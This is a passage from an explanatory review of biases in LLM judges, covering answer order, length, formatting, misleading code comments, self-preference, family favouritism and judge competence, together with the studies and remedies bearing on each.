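Soumik (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines*, instead built pairs of answers that should be judged as ties. In 50 pairs the two answers are identical, in 50 one is an expanded version of the other, and in 50 they have the same content but only one uses markdown, the markup for headings, bullets and bold text. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other. A score of 0 means the judge has no preference, and 1 means it always picks the same kind.

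### Answer order

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. For example, a judge comparing "3.8 is greater than 3.11" with "3.11 is greater than 3.8" might pick whichever comes first, and so endorse both claims when it is asked again with the order swapped.

Soumik tested five judges on the identical answers and found position scores of at most 0.04, which the paper calls negligible. Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7, a newer model, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things on different material.

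A bias score measures how much a judge favours one slot on average, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a judge might compare 100 pairs in both orders, with no ties, and pick the first slot both times on 8 pairs and the second slot both times on 6. Its flip rate is 14%, but its bias score is only 0.02, because 102 of its 200 verdicts go to the first slot and 98 to the second.

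Identical answers are also an easy test when the judge may declare a tie. The same five judges did worse on 400 real pairs from MT-Bench. Soumik ran each pair in both orders and recorded every disagreement as a tie, which raised the share of ties by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the judge. At least that share of verdicts therefore changed with the order.

The remaining difference is how difficult the pairs are. Yang and colleagues used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) shows how much the material matters by comparing the same four small judges on two sets. Swapping the answers changed their verdicts on 17% to 38% of MT-Bench pairs and on 32% to 50% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Random variation doesn't explain these changes. On a sample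 of 100 JudgeBench pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47.

Norman and colleagues found a similar increase in larger models, with the median flip rate rising from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench. Even strong models can struggle with specialised material. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on formal mathematical proofs, the most consistent frontier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had only 70% consistency across the two orders.

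The direction of a model's position bias can vary. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's choices were only about 4 points away from an even split between the slots, compared with 19 points for Qwen 3 8B. These figures measure how far choices lean toward one slot, not how often verdicts flip when the order is swapped. On news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs where order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose the second slot in both orders on 794 of them and the first slot in both orders on one.

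Prompt layout can reverse a judge's position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was shown first on 52% of pairs, even when the order was swapped, and whichever was shown second on 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A finding that a model prefers the first answer may therefore hold only for the prompt used to test it.

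Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't distinguish the better answer, which fits the higher flip rates on hard material. Position bias also has a more mechanical cause. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied the internals of 41 judges and disabled a few attention heads, the components that control which earlier text a model draws on. Disabling the most influential heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. The two explanations are compatible, since a small bias towards one position would matter most when little else separates the answers.

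### Answer length

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers when the extra words add nothing. For example, a judge with this bias may prefer "Great question! Water, which we all use every day, boils at 100 °C when you are at sea level" to "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level", although the longer answer contains no more useful information.

LLM judges probably favor longer answers because models trained on human preferences can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Longer answers are often more complete, and people tend to prefer them. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in the judges' internal activations that tracks length. Removing it moved the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers.

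Soumik's results show that the preference varies between models. The table gives the bias scores for length and formatting, and the results of a separate check in which one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length:

| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose | Picked complete over cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 100% |
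| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 100% |

Soumik concludes that Claude prefers concise answers, but a score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means only six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one, which could easily be chance. The pairs are also flawed because the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original in 16 of them, which means the longer answer was not always the padded one. The high scores for the Gemini models and Llama are more convincing because they are much further from zero.

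Zarei and colleagues found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided comparisons, even though the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then had the models revise their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, and the longer summary won 57% of the time. Some of that drop may reflect differences in content rather than length bias, since 13 words are enough to include another fact.

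The effect of length is easier to isolate in computer code, because functions that never run make a program longer without changing what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether Python programs were correct. It accepted about 37% of the wrong programs in their original form and 53% after the researchers added eight unused functions to each. A single unused function had no consistent effect across judges and languages.

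Norman and colleagues, by contrast, report almost no correlation (below 0.011) between length differences and the verdicts of any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench. They conclude that verbosity bias has shrunk, at least with their prompt. But a correlation across ordinary answers can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. The better models in MT-Bench probably also write more, in which case even an unbiased judge should show some correlation. Values this close to zero are therefore hard to interpret.

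### Formatting

Style bias is a preference for the way an answer looks or sounds. Soumik's test presents the same content once with headings and bullets and once as plain paragraphs. Every judge scored higher on style bias than on any other bias in the study, except Llama, which scored slightly higher on length bias. If there were no ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.76 would mean that it chose the markdown version 88% of the time. The test ran each pair in both orders, so position can't explain the result.

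Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a mistake. To see whether people share this preference, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. This suggests these judges favor formatting more than people do, but two annotators, one of them the paper's author, are too few to say by how much.

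The preference for markdown was strongest for technical subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on mathematics questions. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. Judges may have learned that good technical answers usually have lists and headings, and so may prefer that formatting even when the content is the same.

### False signs of authority

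Moon and colleagues tested whether a comment in a program can change a judge's opinion of it. They collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five programming languages, removed the existing comments and added new ones. Comments have no effect on how a program runs. These are GPT-4o's results for Python:

| Added comment | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
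| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Says an expert wrote the code | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Says "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Says a beginner wrote the code | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Describes the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

Claims of expertise never changed accuracy by more than 5 points across four judges and four programming languages. Claims that a beginner wrote the code had a larger effect on some judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 67% of correct JavaScript programs when they had no comment, but only 48% when a comment attributed them to a beginner.

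A comment that simply called the code correct had the strongest effect. It raised the share of correct Python programs that Llama 3.1 70B accepted from 49% to 83%, and the share of wrong ones from about 17% to 42%. The model's overall accuracy rose from 66% to 71% because it had been far too strict before, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have thought the comment helped.

Asking the judge to write test cases first partly protected against misleading comments. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment on wrong Python programs from 12 points to 7, but accuracy on programs without added comments also fell, from 72% to 67%. People who know that an LLM will grade their text can also tailor it to get a higher score, so scores need extra caution when the party being evaluated has something to gain.

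### Nine set-ups compared

Most studies test one remedy at a time, but Soumik compared nine set-ups on the same five judges: a plain prompt, swapped answer order, a five-part rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer, repeated votes by one model, a panel of different models, and two combinations. The cheaper combination puts the rubric and the reasoning into one prompt and runs it with the answers in both orders.

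The test material was 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, 200 from LLMBar and the purpose-built pairs. The table shows how far three of the set-ups changed agreement with the human or reference verdicts, in percentage points relative to the plain prompt:

| Judge | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
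| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |

Reasoning never reduced agreement, which makes it the safest choice for an untested judge. The rubric alone did little, apart from an 8-point loss for Llama on LLMBar. On MT-Bench, the evidence is strongest for Claude's and Flash's gains from the combined prompt, which remain statistically significant in both of Soumik's analyses after correction for multiple comparisons. Flash with the combined prompt reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per verdict, against 69.5% for Claude at about $0.015. The margins of error overlap, so the two performed about equally well.

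Bias didn't always fall when agreement rose. With the combined prompt, Claude's agreement on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points, but its style score also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. GPT-4o's length score went from −0.04 to +0.28. Reasoning alone reduced style bias somewhat, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. No set-up consistently reduced verbosity bias.

### Judging both orders

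The usual control for order is to call the judge twice per pair, swapping the answers for the second call, and to count contradictory verdicts as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did on MT-Bench. Swapping changes each answer's letter, so a program has to translate the letters back into answers before comparing the verdicts. If the judge outputs A and then B, it has chosen the same answer twice, so only a repeated letter is a contradiction.

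In Soumik's table, judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdict flips seems to help on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar. Much of the difference comes from how the two benchmarks treat ties. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie always counts as wrong. When a verdict flips, one of the two orders gave the right answer, so a single call would be right about half the time. Recording a tie therefore loses about half a point of accuracy for every point of flip rate. GPT-4o's 11-point loss is what one would expect from a flip rate of about 22%.

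On MT-Bench, 24% of the human labels Soumik used are ties, but with the plain prompt every judge except Claude declared ties only 3% or 4% of the time. Adding ties brings those judges closer to the labels. Soumik advises against swapping the order of the answers on adversarial material like LLMBar, but the verdicts on those pairs are just as uncertain if the evaluator doesn't swap. It is better to record order-dependent verdicts separately from genuine ties and send those pairs to a person or a stronger judge.

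Letting the judge itself declare a tie can make its verdicts less consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to a simple preference prompt, verdicts from the two orders disagreed more often in six of eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, the disagreement rate rose from 27% to 39%. Outright reversals became rarer, but the judge often picked a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other.

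Zarei and colleagues had the judge compare the summaries on four criteria, write an analysis for each criterion before deciding, and answer "Equal" where needed. This reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without the analysis or the "Equal" option. But judging by criteria had increased disagreement for most judges in the first place. The full method was better than the original forced choice between two summaries in seven of eight settings and worse in one. It also left the judge undecided much of the time, with the same summary winning in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons.

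The second call may not always be necessary. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from a judge's internal activations during the first call. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, the classifier ranked the flipping pair as riskier 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. This method requires access to the judge's activations, which providers of closed models don't offer.

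Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for bias toward length or formatting. A judge biased toward bullet points will pick the bulleted answer in both orders, so its verdict will look consistent.

### Removing formatting

The obvious remedy for style bias is to convert both answers to plain text before the judge reads them. A program can delete heading marks, asterisks and bullet symbols without changing the words. It should keep code blocks and tables, where the layout carries meaning, and keep all formatting if the user asked for a particular format.

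Soumik recommends this but didn't test it, so its effect on agreement with people is unknown. It probably won't remove the bias entirely, because a bulleted list without its bullets is still a series of short fragments, and a judge may still recognise and prefer that style. An evaluator can check whether formatting decided the results by judging a sample of pairs with and without the markup and seeing whether the win rates change much.

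### Adjusting for length

Before judging, Zarei and colleagues controlled length by having each model revise its summary until it passed a word-count check. This suits summaries, which often have a word limit. For open-ended questions, choosing the right length is part of the model's task, so evaluators usually adjust the scores for length afterwards.

The best-known adjustment comes from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Models could climb it by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each question:

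P(model wins) = σ(θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θₘ − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for question difficulty (γₓ), which may affect the two models differently.

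To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all the questions:

Adjusted win rate = average over x of σ(θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ)

Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes answers that are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the judge prefers the longer answers σ(0.76), or 68%, of the time. Removing the length term changes the win rate to σ(0), or 50%. On the real leaderboard, this adjustment raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

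However, the regression doesn't separate padding from content. It estimates φ from whether a model does better on the questions where its answer is relatively long. If those are also the questions where it included a step that the baseline missed, φ captures the value of that step along with any bias, and setting the length term to zero removes both. Soumik's cut-off answers are an extreme case, because judges were right to prefer the complete versions, which averaged 485 words, to the shortened ones, which averaged 182. A full length adjustment could erase much of that advantage. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting the raw and adjusted win rates together and, where they differ widely, reading some of the longer answers to check whether the extra words add content.

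## Favouring its own or related models' answers

A judge may also favour an answer because of which model wrote it. Self-preference means favouring one's own answer over an equally good one from another model. The problem comes up whenever developers use their strongest model as the judge and also include it in the comparison.

### Why a raw win rate misleads

A model that usually picks its own answers over a rival's may be biased, but its answers may also be better. Suppose it judges 100 pairs, each made up of its own answer and a rival's, and picks its own 75 times. If its answers are better in 70 of those pairs, it picked them only five more times than a perfect judge would have.

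Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the remaining difference into two parts:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, according to an answer key or another independent standard. Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is how often it does so when that answer is worse.

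Suppose the judge above picked its own answer on 63 of the 70 questions where that answer should have won and on 12 of the 30 where it shouldn't have. Then LSP is 0.9, ILSP is 0.4, and the bias is 0.30 × 0.40 − 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05. The judge wrongly picked its own answer 12 times and failed to pick it 7 times when it should have. If it had missed 12 instead of 7, the bias would have been zero, with the same number of wrong picks.

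The net figure can also make a bad judge look biased. A judge that picks winners at random has an LSP and an ILSP of 0.5, so its measured bias is 0.5 − Acc. If its own answers deserve to win 10% of the time, it scores 40 points for bias despite having no preference.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that larger models have less self-preference, but near-random judging by the smallest model probably explains the result. The paper measures self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate three unrelated models give the same answers. When the rival answers came from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. A judge that chose at random would give its own answers a win rate of about 50%, so if the unrelated models gave those answers about 8%, it would score 42 without any self-preference.

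### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this. They kept only the questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference model's answer. They recorded how often the judge voted for its own answer, averaging over both orders of the two answers. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from a different model that had also lost to the reference model on the same question, and had the judge vote again.

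For example, the correct answer might be 12, which the reference model gave, while the judge answered 15 and a third model answered 18. If the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the correct one on 40% of such questions, and for the third model's wrong answer equally often, it is bad at spotting wrong answers whoever wrote them. It shows self-preference only if it votes for its own wrong answers more often than for the third model's.

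The team applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. These covered mathematics, code, multiple-choice knowledge questions, reading comprehension, general requests, translation, truthfulness and two sets of news summaries. The results table has 54 combinations of judge and dataset. In this selection, the middle column follows from the other two:

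| Judge and task | Votes for its own losing answer | Votes for another model's losing answer | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general requests | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
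| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B does appear to choose at random. Qwen2.5-32B voted for its own losing answers less than half as often as Qwen2.5-0.5B did, but twice as often as it voted for other models' losing answers. On general requests, the gap between Qwen models' rates of voting for their own and for other models' losing answers rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. So the larger models made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but a larger share of those mistakes depended on the answer being theirs. Chen and colleagues' measure mainly picks up the fall in mistakes.

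A statistically significant surplus remained in 28 of the 54 cases (52%), averaging about 10 percentage points. In 21 cases, the surplus was zero or negative.

The paper's best-known figure, 89.6%, is the average fall in a judge's vote for its own losing answers once the researchers subtracted the control. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, for example, the vote fell from 54.1% to 20.0 points, a fall of 63%. The 89.6% average leaves out the four news-summary cases, and including them raises it to about 93.5%. The abstract can be read as saying that the surviving cases contain 89.6% of all self-preference, but the table shows that this reading is wrong.

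Negative surpluses count as falls of more than 100% in the average, so they offset the judges that do favour themselves. Llama 3.2 3B on multiple choice, for instance, counts as a fall of 167%. The average therefore does not show that only a tenth of self-preference is real.

The control has weaknesses. Some results rest on few questions (20 for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics), and on open-ended tasks other language models decided which answer was worse. A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it believes that answer is correct, a reason that doesn't apply to a replacement's different wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, and Llama 3.3 70B and the two largest Qwen models still had surpluses of roughly 8 to 13 points.

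### Twenty models and equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested newer models and started from good answers instead of bad ones. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured how often it picked its own answer in both orders and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it picked a designated answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

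Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, picking them both times in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own answers least, picking them both times in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

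Each model's capability was tested on 100 pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured others' answers by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the older DeepSeek-V3-0324 both got 82% of the pairs right, but their biases were +0.226 and +0.024, so a new version of a judge needs its own bias test.

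These results support the claim that a capable judge isn't necessarily neutral. They don't show that bias grows with capability, because the thirteen capable models scored between 81% and 87%, which is too close to rank them on 100 pairs. A bias near zero also doesn't necessarily show that a judge is neutral. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −0.001, but it picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, so its choices depended almost entirely on the order of the answers.

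The baseline used by Yang and colleagues can't fully remove a judge's general preferences, such as favouring long answers, though they say it does. When other models wrote both answers, the choice of designated answer is arbitrary, so a judge that favours bullet points will pick that answer about as often as it rejects it. When one answer is the judge's own, it is always the designated one, so if the judge also writes a lot of bullet points, its preference for them gets counted as self-preference. The swap by Roytburg and colleagues has the same problem, since the replacement answers come in other models' styles.

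The two papers' overall findings are compatible. One attributes most measured self-preference to poor judging, but its 89.6% figure refers to a raw vote rate before any control. Yang and colleagues find significant bias in 17 of 20 models after applying their control. Both papers find that the remaining bias varies in direction, and neither finds that capability reliably removes it. They disagree about particular models. Llama 3.1 8B had a surplus of 6.8 points in its own favour on AlpacaEval in the first study and a bias of −0.060 on questions from the same set in the second. The studies used different rival answers and definitions of self-preference, so a judge's score on one measure is a poor guide to its score on the other.

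### Keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge

Another approach is to test whether a judge rates its own answer higher than other judges do. This controls for the answer's quality and for any style that all the judges favour.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. If a model ranks its own answer third and the other seven models rank it 4.5 on average, the bias is 1.5 places.

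On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the seven outside judges did. All eight favoured themselves, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the grading criteria. In simulated consultations with patients it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. One of the seven outside judges always came from the same developer as the model that wrote the answer, so if related models favour each other, these figures are slightly too low.

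Both Claude models in the study by Ansari and colleagues favoured their own answers, unlike Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the study by Yang and colleagues. The models are newer and the task is different, but the method may also help explain the different results. If Claude ranks its own answer fifth and everyone else ranks it seventh, their method counts this as self-preference, even though Claude preferred four other answers.

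### Favouritism between related models

A judge may favour answers from related models even when it never grades its own. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, each with a larger and a smaller model, and no judge graded its own output. The judges compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders. An answer got full support if it won both times and half support if the verdict changed with the order.

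| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The more obvious calculation, which compares how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others, doesn't separate bias from answer quality. It makes Qwen look very biased, at 16 points, and Yi look neutral, at −0.4, but Qwen had the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. The Yi judge gave Yi answers slightly less than half its support, which was still 7.6 points more than any other judge gave them.

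Controlling for answer length, for estimated quality and for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the favouritism. On 55% of pairs, the verdict flipped when the order of the answers was swapped. Those pairs contribute nothing to the measured differences, so favouritism among the consistent verdicts was probably well above the overall average of 6.7 points.

Not all judges favour related models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8% and 2.6% relative to other judges, but a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on models from its own family.

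Developers now train models to have a particular character, so a model used to monitor another may share its character as well as its underlying network. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character shifted the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories written by models with their own character or from their own family. A general shift in scores matters less than favouritism when ranking models, but it matters a great deal when an output must reach a fixed score to pass.

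### Possible causes

One possible explanation for self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that self-recognition and self-preference are correlated in news summarisation. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment with their control, the self-preference disappeared. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points more often than their own.

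Two other findings count against recognition as the main cause. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each answer, the bias weakened slightly, by 0.09 places, whereas a bias that depends on knowing the author should have strengthened. Garg found that judges were no better at recognising the author's character when the author belonged to their own model family. Author labels can still affect verdicts in their own right, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports shifts in both directions.

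There is better evidence that familiarity explains the bias, since a model assigns higher probabilities to text that resembles its own writing. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each word or word fragment a typical probability of about 50% in answers from their own model family, compared with 25% in answers from other families. The odds that a judge would support an answer were about 35% higher if it came from the judge's own family, and about 12% higher after they accounted for this difference in probability. This is a correlation, so something else that models in a family share could explain both the higher probabilities and the greater support.

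Chen and colleagues tried to change familiarity directly by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. The bias score of Llama 3.1 8B without chat training fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting may also have made the two answers closer in quality. That could explain part of the fall, because a judge that was partly guessing would then have a lower bias score regardless of familiarity, by the coin-toss arithmetic above.

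Shared training data may make models both write and judge alike. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same set of conversations, and their bias scores against each other were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own chat versions. Two models trained this way would probably favour each other over other models. *Preference Leakage* found that judges prefer models that share their training data, including models derived from the judges, according to Kantamneni's summary in *Same-family LLM judge bias is real* (2026).

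A judge may also favour its own answers because it agrees with what they say. The UIUC Conversational AI Lab asked 15 models to rate how persuasive various claims were, and a bare assertion that matched a model's training scored up to 3.4 points higher than an opposing claim with the same structure. A model's own answers will usually match its beliefs, so it can favour them without recognising them or preferring their style. This would be a problem mostly where the beliefs are wrong or the question is a matter of opinion.

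### Controls for self-preference

Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers is easy but isn't enough. Ansari and colleagues hid them and still found a bias in every judge. Asking the judge to reason first isn't dependable either. Roytburg and colleagues tested five judges on three tasks, with and without reasoning. The surplus was significant in nine of the 15 combinations without reasoning and in seven with it. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, it rose from 9 points without reasoning to 19 with it.

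The simplest effective control is to use a judge from a family that isn't in the comparison. "Family" should include any model trained on the judge's outputs, though developers don't always disclose such training. Giving copies of one model different roles is not a substitute, because the copies may all share the same preferences. Kantamneni describes an approval process with this weakness, in which four copies of Claude Opus review proposals as a chief architect, a product officer, an attacker and a researcher.

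If every major developer has a model in the comparison, every judge is related to at least one of the models. An evaluator can assign each pair to a judge unrelated to either model, or combine judges from several families. But Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of families changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

Using a third-party model as the judge prevents a model from favouring its own answers, but doesn't remove any bias that language models share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour matched the model's description of itself in a way that human ratings of the same text did not. Adding more LLM judges would have made that agreement look more convincing without removing the shared bias.

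When a related judge is unavoidable, the evaluator can measure its bias. With an answer key, the evaluator can repeat the swap that Roytburg and colleagues used. Without one, the evaluator needs at least one unrelated judge, preferably several, to grade the same answers. The evaluator can then calculate how much higher the related judge scores its own family, on average, than the unrelated judges do, and compare that difference with the lead being reported. The 6.7-point average in Awuni and colleagues' study is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in one AlpacaEval top ten, where the median gap was 1.09 points.

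A different prompt may reduce the bias but probably won't remove it. Yang and colleagues had four self-favouring judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. Bias fell by 31.5% on average, but most of that came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%. The average reduction for the other three was between 10% and 19%, depending on how the overall average was calculated.

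## Whether the judge understands the question it is grading

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) start from the hypothesis that a judge without a reference answer must in effect solve the question itself and check whether the candidate answer matches. If so, a judge that can't answer a question can't reliably grade answers to it, however carefully the evaluator words the prompt.

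### Judging as solving and comparing

Suppose a question has k possible answers, one of them correct. The judge's competence, c, is the probability that it would answer the question correctly itself. The model rests on three assumptions:

- The judge works out its own answer independently of the candidate answer.
- When the judge's own answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
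- The judge accepts the candidate answer if it matches its own, and otherwise rejects it.

A correct candidate answer matches the judge's own answer whenever the judge is right, so the judge accepts it with probability c. A wrong answer matches only if the judge is also wrong (probability 1 − c) and makes the same mistake (probability 1/(k − 1)), so the judge accepts it with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

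Chen and colleagues combine the two rates in a measure called AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. For a judge that only accepts or rejects,

AUC = ½ × (1 + share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

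Putting in the two probabilities gives

AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

For example, Claude Sonnet correctly answered 62.6% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Under the mathematical model, Sonnet as a judge should accept 62.6% of correct answers and 0.374/3, or about 12.5%, of wrong ones. Its AUC should be ½ × (1 + 0.626 − 0.125), or 0.751, so it would rank a correct answer above a wrong one about three times in four.

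The AUC is above 0.5 only if c is greater than 1/k, so the judge must answer the questions better than chance. With free-text answers, k is so large that two independent mistakes almost never match. The judge then accepts hardly any wrong answers, and the formula becomes AUC = (1 + c)/2. A competence of 0.626 would give 0.813.

### Shared mistakes and easier checks

The second assumption is optimistic, because models trained on similar data often choose the same wrong option. The AUC is ½ × (1 + c − ρ), where ρ is the probability that the judge's own answer matches a wrong candidate answer. If Sonnet shared 30% of the candidate's mistakes instead of 12.5%, its AUC would be 0.663. A judge with a competence of 0.4 and a ρ of 0.5 would have an AUC of 0.45, so it would rank wrong answers above correct ones more often than the reverse, even though it answers four-option questions better than chance.

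The formula is therefore an upper limit. Random noise in the scores also pulls the AUC towards 0.5. Competence above 1/k is necessary for useful judging but doesn't guarantee it.

The limit applies only when the judge must rely solely on its own solution. Checking an answer can be much easier than solving the problem, as when the answer is in the wrong units or a proof contains an obvious error. A rubric, source document or reference answer also gives the judge something else to check against. Chen and colleagues restrict the model to questions with a single correct answer and to judges without such help.

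### Why easy and hard questions must not be pooled

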